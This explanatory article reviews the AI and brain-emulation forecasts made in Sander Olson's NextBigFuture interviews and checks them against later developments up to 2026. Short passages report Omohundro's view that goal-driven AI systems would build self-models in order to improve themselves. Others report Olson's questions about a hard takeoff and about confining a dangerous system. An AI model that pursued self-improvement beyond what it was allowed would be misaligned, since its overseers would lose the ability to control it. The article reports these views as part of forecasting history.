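# AI forecasts in Sander Olson's NextBigFuture interviews

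## What did Sander Olson ask about the future of AI, and whom?

Sander Olson interviewed scientists, inventors and futurists about technologies that were still years or decades away. Many of the interviews appeared on NextBigFuture, a science and technology blog that Brian Wang edits. *Sander Olson Interviews Ray Kurzweil* (Olson, 2006), an earlier interview with the inventor and futurist, was for CRNano.org, the site of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. At least seven of the NextBigFuture interviews, published between about 2009 and 2020, deal with artificial intelligence (AI) or computer models of the brain.

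Olson asked people from quite different professions when machines would match human intelligence, by what route, at what cost and with what results. Only some of the pages carry a date, and the others have to be dated from their text. *Next Big Future Interview* (Omohundro, 2011) reproduces one of the conversations on a personal website with its original date, 7 July 2011.

| Interviewee | Occupation at the time | Date |
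|---|---|---|
| Ben Goertzel | AI researcher and entrepreneur | 2009, before the fall |
| Itamar Arel | Computer engineer, University of Tennessee | About 2009 |
| Henry Markram | Neuroscientist, head of the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne | About 2009 |
| Robin Hanson | Economist, George Mason University | 2010 |
| Steve Omohundro | Computer scientist, head of the startup Omai Systems | 7 July 2011 |
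| Randal Koene | Neuroscientist working towards copying brains into computers | August 2011 or soon after |
| Ben Goertzel (second interview) | AI researcher and entrepreneur | 2020 |

Most of the interviewees count forward from the day of the conversation, so misdating an interview by a year shifts its forecasts by a year. "Within twenty years" means by 2029 for someone speaking in 2009 and by 2031 for someone speaking in 2011. Goertzel's first interview has no date, but in it he mentions a workshop planned for fall 2009, so it took place before then. When Olson interviewed Koene, he had just returned from AGI 2011, a research conference held in August of that year.

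The interviews consist of a short introduction followed by questions and answers. Olson prepares (several questions start from something the interviewee has written), but he seldom presses and usually lets an evasive answer stand. The printed text is also an incomplete record of what the two people said. In the 2006 interview, Kurzweil refers to "the hardware requirement, which you mentioned", but the printed question is about the robotics industry and doesn't mention hardware. Under a question on self-awareness, Omohundro first describes the business of Omai Systems, which looks like the answer to another question that was cut in editing. The answers are therefore better evidence than the exact wording of the questions.

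### The recurring questions

Olson most often asked when artificial general intelligence or an artificial brain would arrive. Olson never asked in these interviews when "the singularity" would come, so any date for it that a reader takes from the series is inferred from an answer about something else. Olson did ask Kurzweil when he had first encountered the term, and asked Omohundro what he understood by it and whether he considered himself a "singulitarian".

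Omohundro gave no date. Olson had asked how anyone could run an AI programme modelled on the Apollo moon landings when researchers disagreed so widely about method. Omohundro replied that Apollo had faced fairly well-defined problems and that general AI did not yet have a list of such problems. He then mentioned a roadmap by Goertzel that projected human-level AI in 2023 for $25 million. He said Goertzel might be right, but he was not comfortable making that kind of prediction. His refusal belongs in any tally of the forecasts, because leaving out people who decline to name a year makes the group look more confident than it was.

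Another recurring question is whether a thinking machine has to copy the brain. Olson asked Omohundro what he would tell critics who hold that digital computation cannot amount to thinking. Omohundro conceded that they could be right, since nobody can know until someone builds such a machine. But he said most neuroscientists believe that intelligence comes from biochemical reactions, which a digital computer should be able to simulate accurately. He thought this brute-force method would probably work, but that there were much better ones. Kurzweil told Olson that engineers would need the principles by which the brain remembers, reasons and recognises patterns, but not necessarily a copy of every dendrite and ion channel.

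Olson often asked about hardware and money together, as rival explanations for slow progress. When Olson asked Omohundro for the single biggest impediment, Omohundro ruled out hardware because the computers of 2011 could already do far more than researchers were getting out of them. He said funding was a real obstacle, since people work on what someone will pay for and most of the money went to narrow systems with near-term uses. Another obstacle was ignorance about the brain, as neuroscientists still disagreed about how it stores memories, learns and even computes.

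Olson also asked what an interviewee would do with a multibillion-dollar budget to bring about general AI quickly. Omohundro rejected that aim. He would first pay for a plan to bring such systems safely into society, and then for systems with mathematically provable limits, which engineers could use to design stronger ones. For research, he preferred to fund several approaches and compare them on the same sub-problems. Other interviewees were more willing to say how much general AI would cost, and their forecasts often depend on someone paying for it.

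Olson asked Kurzweil whether every field of technology was growing exponentially, including textiles and cars. Kurzweil said that only information technologies were, and that a field becomes one once its practitioners can treat their material as information. He thought biology had recently become one, but energy and transport had not. This answer limits the claim considerably, since a general belief in acceleration would not by itself give a date for anything.

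Olson also asked, in various wordings, whether the machine would be sentient. He asked Omohundro whether a computer could have a high degree of general intelligence without being self-aware. Omohundro defines intelligence as the ability to solve problems using limited resources, which does not require a system to have a model of itself. He expected many goal-driven systems to acquire one anyway, because improving themselves would help them reach almost any goal and they could not do that without understanding how they work. He left open whether such a self-model is what people mean by self-awareness. Sentience, the capacity to feel, is different from self-awareness, so an interviewee can consistently say that a machine would have one but not the other.

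Olson asked Omohundro whether intelligence has an upper limit, whether a "hard takeoff" (a very fast rise from human-level to far greater ability) was more likely than a soft one, and whether engineers could confine a dangerous system inside a sealed test environment.

### What the words mean

Human-level AI is a machine that can do the range of intellectual work an adult human can. Some interviewees set a higher standard for it than others. Kurzweil calls it "strong AI" and includes emotional intelligence, which he described to Olson as its cutting edge.

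Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that learns and reasons across many kinds of task. Engineers build narrow AI, by contrast, for a single job such as spotting credit card fraud. The term "AGI" was fairly new when Olson used it. The AI researcher Peter Voss co-coined it in 2002, according to MPCR Lab's *Principles of AGI with Peter Voss*. Most of the interviewees treat AGI and human-level AI as the same thing. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field.

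The neuroscience terms "brain simulation" and "whole brain emulation" are easy to confuse. A brain simulation is a computer model of a brain's cells and connections, and it may represent a generic brain. A whole brain emulation is a copy of one particular person's brain, accurate enough to behave as that brain would, so a laboratory could succeed completely at simulation and still be unable to emulate anyone's brain.

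The technological singularity is the least precise of these terms. It generally means a point at which machine intelligence changes the world so fast that nobody can foresee what follows. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958 that he and John von Neumann had talked of accelerating technology approaching "some essential singularity" in history. Kurzweil, speaking to Olson, compared the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, past which an observer cannot easily see, and expected people to merge with their machines as it approached. Omohundro disliked the term because it presupposes a fast, unpredictable future, and he wanted development to be slow and careful.

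A conditional forecast applies only if something else happens first, which in these interviews is usually funding. If the money never arrives, a missed date does not show that the forecaster was wrong about the technology, but the forecast becomes hard to test.

### Introductions that sharpen the answers

The interview answers are safer to quote than the introductions, because some introductions give different figures. In the first Goertzel interview, Goertzel gives a 70% chance within twenty years, but the introduction gives 80%. Koene's answer is 20 to 40 years, or between 2031 and 2051, but the introduction to his interview gives only twenty years.

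Both changes make the forecast bolder. Two cases are too few to establish a habit, but they are enough that only the answers are safe to check against events. Headlines can exaggerate too. Omohundro's interview was published as a piece on "the future of superintelligence", but the word "superintelligence" doesn't appear in any of the questions or answers.

### What others expected at the time

Kurzweil's 2006 interview is useful for comparison because he made a firm forecast and explained his method. He had been modelling technology trends since about 1980, at first to time his own inventions. He told Olson that measures such as the price-performance of computing follow smooth exponential curves, roughly doubling each year, and that the rate of growth slowly increases. He expected a billionfold gain in 25 years. Doubling every year would give only about 33 million, so his figure depends on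 growth speeding up enough to bring the average doubling time down to ten months.

Kurzweil expected that by 2020 a single chip would perform 10¹⁶ instructions per second, enough in his estimate to emulate one human brain. He called this relatively uncontroversial. The more contested part was the software, which he expected to come from reverse-engineering the brain. As evidence, he cited scanning resolution that doubled every year and working simulations of a couple of dozen brain regions. He expected researchers to understand the brain's principles of operation well within twenty years, and told Olson that both the hardware and the software would be ready at the end of the 2020s. The argument is weakest where it moves from data to understanding. Scanning resolution can double every year without understanding of memory improving at the same rate, and five years later Omohundro still listed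 memory among the basic questions that were unsettled.

Kurzweil thought economic incentives would drive AI forward, with basic research in a supporting role, so his forecast date did not depend on a grant. He distinguished human-level AI from the singularity, which he placed in the 2040s, when the machine intelligence built in a single year would be a billion times as powerful as all human brains together. Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ray Kurzweil* gives the year as 2045 and reports that he still held to it long after he announced it in a book.

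Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who did most to popularise the idea of the singularity, expected it sooner than Kurzweil did. In 1993 he said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, and he kept that window in *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010), notes for a talk to a conference on applied AI. He meant the arrival of beings who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative respect, so he expected superintelligence by about the year in which Kurzweil expected machines to match humans.

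Vinge's window also covers more than AI. He listed four routes to the singularity: AI itself, the amplification of human intelligence, people combined with computer networks, and an environment full of tiny networked sensors and processors. He considered this breadth one of the strongest arguments for expecting the singularity, since so many separate projects might lead to it. He called the singularity the most likely "non-catastrophic" outcome, which leaves room for a war or some other disaster to prevent it.

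Two surveys from 2011 included more than two famous enthusiasts. Both are listed in LessWrong's *Muehlhauser interview series on AGI*, a page on a similar set of expert interviews that Luke Muehlhauser began in 2012. Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel questioned 21 people at the 2009 AGI conference for the first survey. Most expected human-level AI within the coming decades, and they doubted that massive funding would do much, especially if it went to only a few approaches. This survey is hardly an independent check on Olson's interviewees, because one of them helped write it and the respondents were attending a conference in his field. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford University collected 35 answers for the second survey at a conference on machine intelligence. The median respondent gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050.

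Vincent Müller and Bostrom ran a larger survey in 2012 and 2013, inviting 549 people and getting 170 replies. They asked when a machine would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median answers were a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. The median year for a 50% chance was 2040 among people from the AGI conferences and 2050 among the most-cited AI researchers, though only 29 of the 100 researchers in that second group replied. People who thought the question silly may well have ignored the invitation, so the field as a whole could have expected such a machine even later. Goertzel's 70% chance by 2029 was far higher than the survey medians, which suggest that a typical respondent would have put the chance by that year between 10% and 50%.

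## Could a small team build human-level AI within ten years?

Two of the researchers Olson interviewed in 2009 were trying to build human-level AI. Ben Goertzel led OpenCog, an open-source project to combine several kinds of AI in one system, and Itamar Arel ran a machine intelligence laboratory at the University of Tennessee. Both thought that a small team with enough money could build human-level AI in about ten years.

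### Goertzel's odds

In 2009, Goertzel put the chance of human-level AI within ten years at 80% if funding was generous, and he thought $3 million a year would be enough. At the funding levels of the time, he put the chance at 70% by 2029 and 98% by 2039.

Goertzel thought that researchers already had the ideas they needed and that large server farms might already have the computing power, so the obstacle was money. Three million dollars a year pays for perhaps twenty engineers, so he evidently saw the remaining work as engineering that required no expensive discoveries.

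Goertzel had been making this case for some time. In Shapira's 2026 podcast interview, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, he recalls giving talks around 2007 titled "Human Level AGI in 10 Years If We Really, Really Try", so his forecast was already conditional on effort.

### Arel's two-part machine

Arel's forecast, published in October 2009, was bolder because it had an early milestone. He expected that about $10 million would be enough to produce a "baby" AGI in three to five years, between 2012 and 2014, with rudimentary sentience and the reasoning ability of a three-year-old child. He thought funding would then stop being a problem, because everyone could see that AGI was within reach, and that a machine equal to a human adult could follow by 2019.

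Olson asked whether Arel could build an AGI immediately if someone gave him a petaflop supercomputer, one that performs 10¹⁵ calculations a second. Arel replied that a fairly modest cluster of servers would probably be enough for a rudimentary AGI. He considered this a main advantage of not copying the brain, since simulating neurons and synapses accurately takes enormous computing power.

His design combined two methods. The first, deep machine learning, infers the state of the world from raw input such as camera pixels. The input passes through a stack of layers, each of which detects regularities in the output of the layer below, starting with edges, then shapes, then objects and events. The top layer produces a compact summary of the state. The system has to infer this state because its sensors never capture everything at once. For example, a ball that has rolled behind a sofa is still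 part of the state of the room, although no pixel shows it.

The system uses reinforcement learning to choose an action based on the summary. After each action it gets a reward or a penalty and revises its estimate of how good that action is in that situation. Standard reinforcement learning aims to maximize the expected total of rewards over time, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The action changes the world, new input arrives, and the cycle repeats. The summary lets the system recognize situations it has met before, even though almost every camera image is different. If there were no rewards, the system would only describe the world and not act in it.

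Arel took the idea from animal learning. *Reward-Driven Learning and the Threat of an Adversarial Artificial General Intelligence Singularity* (Arel, 2011) argues that rewards drive learning in mammals, and it counts signals the brain generates internally as rewards. A machine built this way could learn without a teacher scoring every move.

Within the month, the blogger Al Fin objected to the forecast in *The Impossible Optimism of the Quest for AGI* (22 October 2009), calling Arel's optimism "almost surreal". Al Fin thought AGI was possible and found Arel's research encouraging. But he complained that AI researchers estimate the brain's computing power, assume that a machine with similar power will be intelligent, and refuse to look at how the brain works. He also thought that building AGI required people trained in all of philosophy, neuroscience, psychology and mathematics, and that no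 university was training them.

Al Fin was right about the date, but his reason has held up less well. The strongest AI systems of 2026 came from companies that mostly did treat the brain as a black box and made progress by adding computing power and data. Robin Hanson, whom Olson interviewed a year later, doubted for different reasons that programmers could write a human-level AI by hand.

Arel and Goertzel also worked together on *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), which grew out of discussions of an AGI roadmap and adopts a practical goal for measuring progress. Omohundro had told Olson that the field lacked this kind of groundwork.

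### Can a forecast fail if nobody pays for it?

In 2020 Olson asked Goertzel about OpenCog's 2011 roadmap, which had listed "Full-On Human Level AGI" for 2019 to 2021. No such system had appeared. Goertzel replied that the project had never received the funding. He added that the neural networks other companies were scaling up would not reach AGI.

The reply about money is logically sound, because Goertzel's 80% was conditional on funding. To turn it into a plain forecast for 2019, one also needs the chance that the money would arrive:

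P(AGI by 2019) = P(funded) × 0.8 + P(not funded) × q

Here q is the chance of success by 2019 without the funding. If the chance of funding were 10% and q were 20%, the overall chance of success would be 26%. A reader who remembered only "80% in ten years" would think the chance was about three times as high.

The reasoning behind a conditional forecast can still be wrong, and there is now more evidence about Goertzel's. Other laboratories with the same aim had far more than $3 million a year. Google bought the London company DeepMind in 2014, and OpenAI began in 2015 with pledges of $1 billion. Neither had human-level AI in 2019. Goertzel can answer that they were following other designs, but his claim then depends on the merits of his own design, about which there is little evidence. In another roadmap, *From here to AGI*, Goertzel and Yu concede that complex architectures of this kind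 "remain partially implemented and inadequately tested".

SingularityNET, the organisation Goertzel leads, did raise about $36 million in December 2017 by selling its own digital tokens, enough for more than ten years at $3 million a year. But the money came only two years before the deadline and was also for an online marketplace for AI services, so it is a poor test of the 2009 forecast. It does make lack of money a weaker explanation for anything still missing in the late 2020s.

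The claim about hardware has fared worst. OpenAI reported that training GPT-3, its 2020 language model, took about 3,640 petaflop-days of computing. The petaflop machine in Olson's question to Arel would have needed about ten years to do that, and GPT-3 was well short of human-level AI. A better design might need much less computing, but nobody has built one that does.

Goertzel's forecast for 2029 is easier to judge, although its condition was not met either. He gave human-level AI a 70% chance by then if funding stayed at 2009 levels, and the field has since received far more. If money helps at all, as he has always argued, the chance should now be higher than 70%. He therefore could not blame a lack of money if human-level AI had not arrived by the end of 2029.

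### What scaled-up networks have done since 2020

Later results can test Goertzel's other reply, that scaled-up networks would not reach AGI. The nonprofit METR measures AI systems by their "time horizon", which Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) define as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. They timed people with relevant expertise on a large set of tasks and then gave the same tasks to the models. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025.

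Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. They found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that models usually matched or beat the skilled people tested on coding and optimisation.

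The models did worse on tasks that depend on judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Time horizons may overstate what models can do in an ordinary workplace. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Real research tasks are messier than test tasks and rarely come with an automatic check.

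The Remote Labor Index is closer to paid work. It consists of 240 real projects from the freelance site Upwork, in fields from architecture to animation. A project counts as a success if a reasonable client would accept the result. Professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 in *AI打工大排行* (2026). The best AI agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects in October 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 16.1% in July 2026. Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 that November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

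That is a sixteenfold rise in about a year, but AI still fails to complete more than half of the projects. 新智元 reports that, on this index, tasks that take people longer were not consistently harder for AI, contrary to the assumption behind time horizons.

The ability is uneven. Anthropic also reports that, during testing, the new models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, designed three working electronic devices from scratch and, in 30 hours, translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. Very few adults could do any of these. Yet *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that when the research group Epoch AI gave Fable 5.2 and five other models tasks from its own staff's work, none met its standard for an employee. A month earlier, in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026),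 the leading models had scored 65% on average on such tasks, which include graphic design and planning research projects.

Whether this amounts to AGI depends on the definition. The business professor Ethan Mollick defines it as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he judges the new model "almost" there, with gaps that are harder to describe than the simple errors of earlier systems. His definition leaves out dealing with other people and most whole jobs. No public system had reached human level across the full range of adult intellectual work by December 2026, so Goertzel's 2020 claim has not been refuted. But scaled-up networks have come much closer than his reply suggested, and closer than any system he designed.

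### What it cost

The leading laboratories spent far more than either man had asked for. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. Training that one model cost ten times Arel's whole budget and more than three times what Goertzel wanted for a decade.

Using a finished system costs far less than building one. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) puts the average cost of a task on one set of tests at $26.54, with a running time of 45 minutes. The July evaluation on the Remote Labor Index allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. The 240 projects were worth a little over $144,000, or about $600 each. A small team with a budget like Arel's can therefore afford to use such a system in 2026, but it could not have built one.

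Arel was right that a convincing demonstration would end the funding problem. Goertzel told Shapira that this is roughly what happened when ChatGPT appeared, and that until then the people who controlled the resources had not been willing to really try. The demonstration came about a decade later than Arel expected, from a company that was already rich.

### How close Arel came to today's design

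Arel named the two methods that matter most in current AI. Developers first train a large neural network to predict text, which gives it a broad internal model of language and the world. They then use reinforcement learning to reward it for solving problems. Epoch AI found that recent progress has accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and so supply the reward. Few people in 2009 would have predicted that combination, and Arel deserves more credit for his choice of methods than for his dates.

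In 2013, DeepMind built the system closest to Arel's plan. A deep network processed the pixels of Atari games, and reinforcement learning was used to learn which moves to make. The system learned to play several games from the screen alone and beat a human expert at some of them. It appeared within Arel's window for the baby AGI, but combining the two methods had produced only a set of narrow game players, none of which could reason like a three-year-old.

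Current systems added an enormous body of human writing, which a language model learns from before it acts at all. Arel planned instead for his machine to learn from its own experience, growing from infant to adult as it acted and collected rewards. A language model never passes through a stage that resembles a three-year-old, and it can check a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem before it can reliably do an ordinary office job. It also stops learning in the usual sense once training ends, because its developers freeze the connection strengths in the network, whereas Arel's machine would have kept adjusting its own.

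Arel moved to commercial work on narrower problems. In 2017 he founded Apprente, which made voice systems that take orders in restaurants. McDonald's bought the company in 2019, the year he had expected AGI to match a human adult. He later co-founded Tenyx, which built voice agents for customer service, and joined Salesforce when it bought the firm.

### Goertzel's position since 2020

Goertzel has given new dates several times. The Stiles-Nicholson Brain Institute lists his 2023 talk "AGI is 5 Years Away!". In Koetsier's *AGI in 3 to 8 years*, from early 2024, he gave that range and used "a really smart human on their best day" as the standard. In 2026 he told Shapira that 2029 was still a good estimate, though it might be 2027 or 2032.

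| Year of forecast | Human-level AI expected |
|---|---|
| About 2007 | Within ten years, "if we really, really try" |
| 2009, with generous funding | 80% by 2019 |
| 2009, at existing funding | 70% by 2029, 98% by 2039 |
| 2011, OpenCog roadmap | 2019 to 2021 |
| 2023 | About 2028 |
| 2024 | 2027 to 2032 |
| 2026 | About 2029, possibly 2027 to 2032 |

The dates Goertzel gave that depended on funding for his kind of work have all passed, but his forecast for a world that carried on as it was has hardly changed in seventeen years. He told Shapira that he had agreed at the time with Kurzweil's date of 2029. He thinks Kurzweil's curves worked so well because they already reflected how much people would be willing to invest.

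He is still skeptical of neural networks, but less than he was. He told Koetsier that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, might make up 20% of an eventual AGI. The rest would include logical reasoning and evolutionary learning, in which a program mutates and recombines candidate solutions. He had assumed that only AGI could have a very broad economic effect, but to his surprise, he now thought that systems short of it might replace 80% to 95% of human jobs, because most work repeats what someone has done before.

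By 2026 his main objection was that the network is frozen after training. A network that keeps training tends to overwrite what it learned earlier, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting, and he doubts that more computing power alone will fix it. He accepts that the recent gains depend on scale, but denies that scale alone produced them. As evidence, he told Shapira that a leak of some 600,000 lines of code from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, showed how much conventional software surrounds the network.

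Results from the Remote Labor Index partly support Goertzel's view that the software around a neural network matters. According to 新智元, the July scores rose partly because the evaluators added a second AI agent that inspects each piece of work as a demanding client would and sends it back for correction. But that agent is itself a language model. So far the surrounding software mostly directs and checks a large network, whereas Goertzel expected such a network to be a minor part of the whole system.

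Some forecasters now expect AI to surpass people at AI research before his date. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean roughly the point at which a company would prefer AI researchers alone to the best human team without AI. They moved their dates earlier after METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, with AI responsible for most of the speedup.

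## Would simulating the human brain produce AI first?

Goertzel and Arel wanted to build a mind without copying the brain, but three of Olson's other interviewees focused on simulating or copying it. Henry Markram, head of the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne, was simulating brain tissue cell by cell. The economist Robin Hanson expected engineers to copy a human brain into a computer long before programmers could write software to match it, and the neuroscientist Randal Koene was working towards such copies.

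| Interviewee | What he expected | Time from the interview | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markram | Models of the human brain | About 10 years | About 2019 |
| Hanson | Whole brain emulation | About 30 years | About 2040 |
| Hanson | AGI that programmers write by hand | A century or more | 2110 or later |
| Koene | Whole brain emulation | 20 to 40 years, depending on effort | 2031 to 2051 |

### The gap in Markram's own figures

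Markram expected intelligence to emerge from a model once its biology was accurate enough, and he told Olson that such models would gradually replace AI. Kurzweil also wanted to learn from the brain, but only to extract principles that engineers could reuse, whereas Markram wanted to model the cells themselves.

In about 2009 his team could simulate 100,000 detailed neurons and 10 million synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to each other. Each second of brain activity took 10 to 100 seconds of computing. Markram put the human brain at 100 billion neurons. If the work grows in proportion to the number of neurons, running a human brain in real time would take this many times more computing:

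(10¹¹ ÷ 10⁵) × (10 to 100) = 10⁷ to 10⁸

That is ten million to a hundred million times more. Even a model as slow as the existing one would need a million times more.

The gap is even wider when measured in synapses. Markram's model had only 100 synapses per neuron, whereas Blue Brain's later model of the mouse neocortex had about 8,000. At that density, a human brain would have 800 trillion synapses, 80 million times as many as the 2009 model.

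Computing power that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in a decade, while growing a millionfold would require doubling every six months. In 2020, Mackenzie asked Markram in *The Markram Interviews Part Three* whether he had failed to meet his ten-year goal. Markram said that a human brain would need a computer 1,000 times as powerful as the one his team was using, which is about how far annual doubling would have fallen short of a millionfold increase. He also said that the human brain was not yet on the project's roadmap.

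Markram gave Mackenzie other reasons for the delay. He had expected neuroscientists to share far more data and to agree on standards for labelling it. He also said that his public statements were a vision and that the grants had promised narrower scientific milestones. Data was in short supply, but better sharing would not have closed the computing gap already visible in his own 2009 figures.

### What Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project delivered

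Blue Brain ran from 2005 to the end of 2024. Markram told The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week* in January 2026 that the Swiss government had given him 330 million Swiss francs for it. Blue Brain Project's *Press Resources* lists final totals of 70 million neurons and 88 billion synapses. The neuron count is 700 times the 2009 figure and about the number in a mouse brain, but 0.07% of Markram's figure for a human brain. Markram gave Mackenzie the same synapse count in 2020 for the 11 million neurons of the mouse neocortex, so the final neuron and synapse totals may not describe a single network.

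Accounts differ on how complete the mouse model is. The Blue Brain Project website lists a simulation of the whole mouse brain among the project's achievements. The project's *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* describes detailed models for most parts of the mouse brain and simplified ones for less understood areas. Markram was more modest in 2026, when he spoke of parts of the mouse and rat brains and "small pieces" of the human brain.

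Markram also founded the Human Brain Project, a European collaboration that began in 2013, and said it could simulate the human brain at the level of cells within a decade. It ended in 2023 without doing so. According to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, the project received €607 million of a promised €1 billion.

The Human Brain Project is a poor test of Markram's approach, and Blue Brain a better one, because he led Blue Brain to the end but soon lost control of the Human Brain Project. In 2014 he and the other two members of its executive committee cut much of the research on cognition. Eighteen laboratories left, and more than 150 scientists signed a protest letter. The board dissolved the committee in February 2015, and the project then restored cognitive research and gave more weight to shared tools.

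The later Human Brain Project produced a 3D atlas with maps of some 200 brain areas, and EBRAINS, an online platform for brain data and simulation. It also mapped about 5 million neurons and 40 billion synapses in one region of the hippocampus, which is important for memory. In *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment*, a review for the European Commission, Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues (2024) praise the atlas and the platform. But they find that work linking the smallest scales of the brain to behaviour is at an early stage, and that most researchers cannot get the computing power to simulate large models cell by cell.

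### A brain in general, or somebody's brain

Koene wanted a copy of one particular person's brain. Markram's work would not have provided one even if it had succeeded completely, because Blue Brain's tissue models represent averages over many animals.

The Human Brain Project did produce models of individual people's brains. Its researchers combined epilepsy patients' brain scans with a mathematical model to locate the source of their seizures, and a trial of the method recruited 356 people at 11 French hospitals. But scans of a living person cannot show single neurons, so these models capture what is particular to a person's brain only at a coarse scale.

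In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) also require an emulation to produce the brain's outputs through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. Their example is a language model trained on a person's diary. It might imitate the writer well, but if someone asked it about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

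### Hanson's three requirements

Hanson has long compared emulation to moving old software to a new computer. A programmer who writes an emulator, a program that imitates the old machine, can run the old software without knowing how it works. Similarly, a sufficiently faithful copy of a brain's parts and connections should think as the original did. Its builders would have to know how each part responds to signals, but they would not need a theory of intelligence.

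Programmers writing AGI by hand would need such a theory, and Hanson thought that would take a century or more. He later explained his pessimism by writing that when he asked experienced AI researchers how far their own subfield had moved towards human-level ability in twenty years, they usually said 5 to 10% of the way. At that pace, reaching human-level ability would take 200 to 400 years in total.

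Emulation, on his account, required three things: fast computers, cheap scanning, and good models of how each kind of brain cell processes signals.

Computers have advanced the most. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that each neuron in a simplified mouse brain model needs 0.3 to 4 million operations a second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. At those rates, the human brain's 86 billion neurons would need roughly 26 to 340 petaflops and 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, though more realistic neurons would need more. Japan's Fugaku supercomputer already exceeds 400 petaflops, according to the Allen Institute, which supplied the biological data for a mouse cortex simulation run on it. Neuroscience News' *Supercomputer Builds Most Detailed Mouse Cortex Simulation* reports that the model has about 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. Memory and the speed at which chips can exchange data are now tighter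 limits than processing speed.

In 2026 a team also showed that a network of simple spiking neurons could be scaled up on Germany's JUPITER supercomputer to the size of the human cerebral cortex, with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, as Futurism reported. The network matches the cortex only in size, because nobody has a wiring diagram of a human cortex.

Scanning is much further behind. To map a brain's wiring, researchers cut preserved tissue into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. AI then traces every neuron through the stack, and people correct its errors. The largest volume of human brain mapped this way is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. It contains about 16,000 cells, and people have fully checked only 104 of them. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is also a cubic millimetre, with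 about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses.

Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of reconstructing one neuron at $16,500 for the first worm map, from 1986, and about $100 for recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, reconstructing a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. The cost per neuron has halved roughly every five years, and at that rate it would reach about $14 by 2040, or $1.2 trillion for a human brain. The real cost could be higher because mammalian neurons are large and hard to trace. Hanson's date therefore requires costs to fall much faster than they have. They might, because better AI is reducing manual checking and new microscopy methods may be cheaper.

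The third requirement is the most doubtful, because a wiring diagram gives the number of connections between two neurons, but a model also needs the strength of each connection and how the receiving cell will respond. Researchers can try to fill in these values by recording living neurons, but in mice they can record only about a million at once, around 1% of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues consider inferring function from structure an unsolved problem.

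The worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, shows how much this matters. Biologists have had its wiring diagram since 1986. Forty years later, computer models can reproduce its zigzag crawl and some simple responses, but not its full range of behaviour. When researchers stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and measured the effect across 23,433 pairs, the signals often did not follow the wiring diagram, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses. Hanson may be right that emulation needs no theory of intelligence, but it needs a great deal of knowledge about cells, and biologists still don't have enough to emulate this worm.

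### The fruit fly as a first target

Olson asked Koene whether a fruit fly would be a more sensible first target than a human. A fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons, and a person's has some 600,000 times as many. Much of the field has since concentrated on the fly. Google and the Janelia research campus released a map of half a female fly's brain, with 25,000 neurons, in 2020. A map of an entire female brain followed in 2024, and one of a male's complete brain and nerve cord in September 2026. The male map has more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, and took a decade. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, describe it as the largest brain map yet by number of neurons, but still consider modelling the human brain "out of reach".

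Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the 2024 map into a working model with very few assumptions. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs, loses some of the total over time, and fires when the total reaches a threshold:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + I

Here V is the neuron's voltage, V₀ its resting level, τ the time it takes to settle back to that level, and I the input from other neurons. The strength of each connection is the number of synapses times a single constant for the whole brain, and is negative if the connection suppresses firing. All neurons have the same properties. The model nevertheless reproduced some of the circuit activity behind feeding and grooming.

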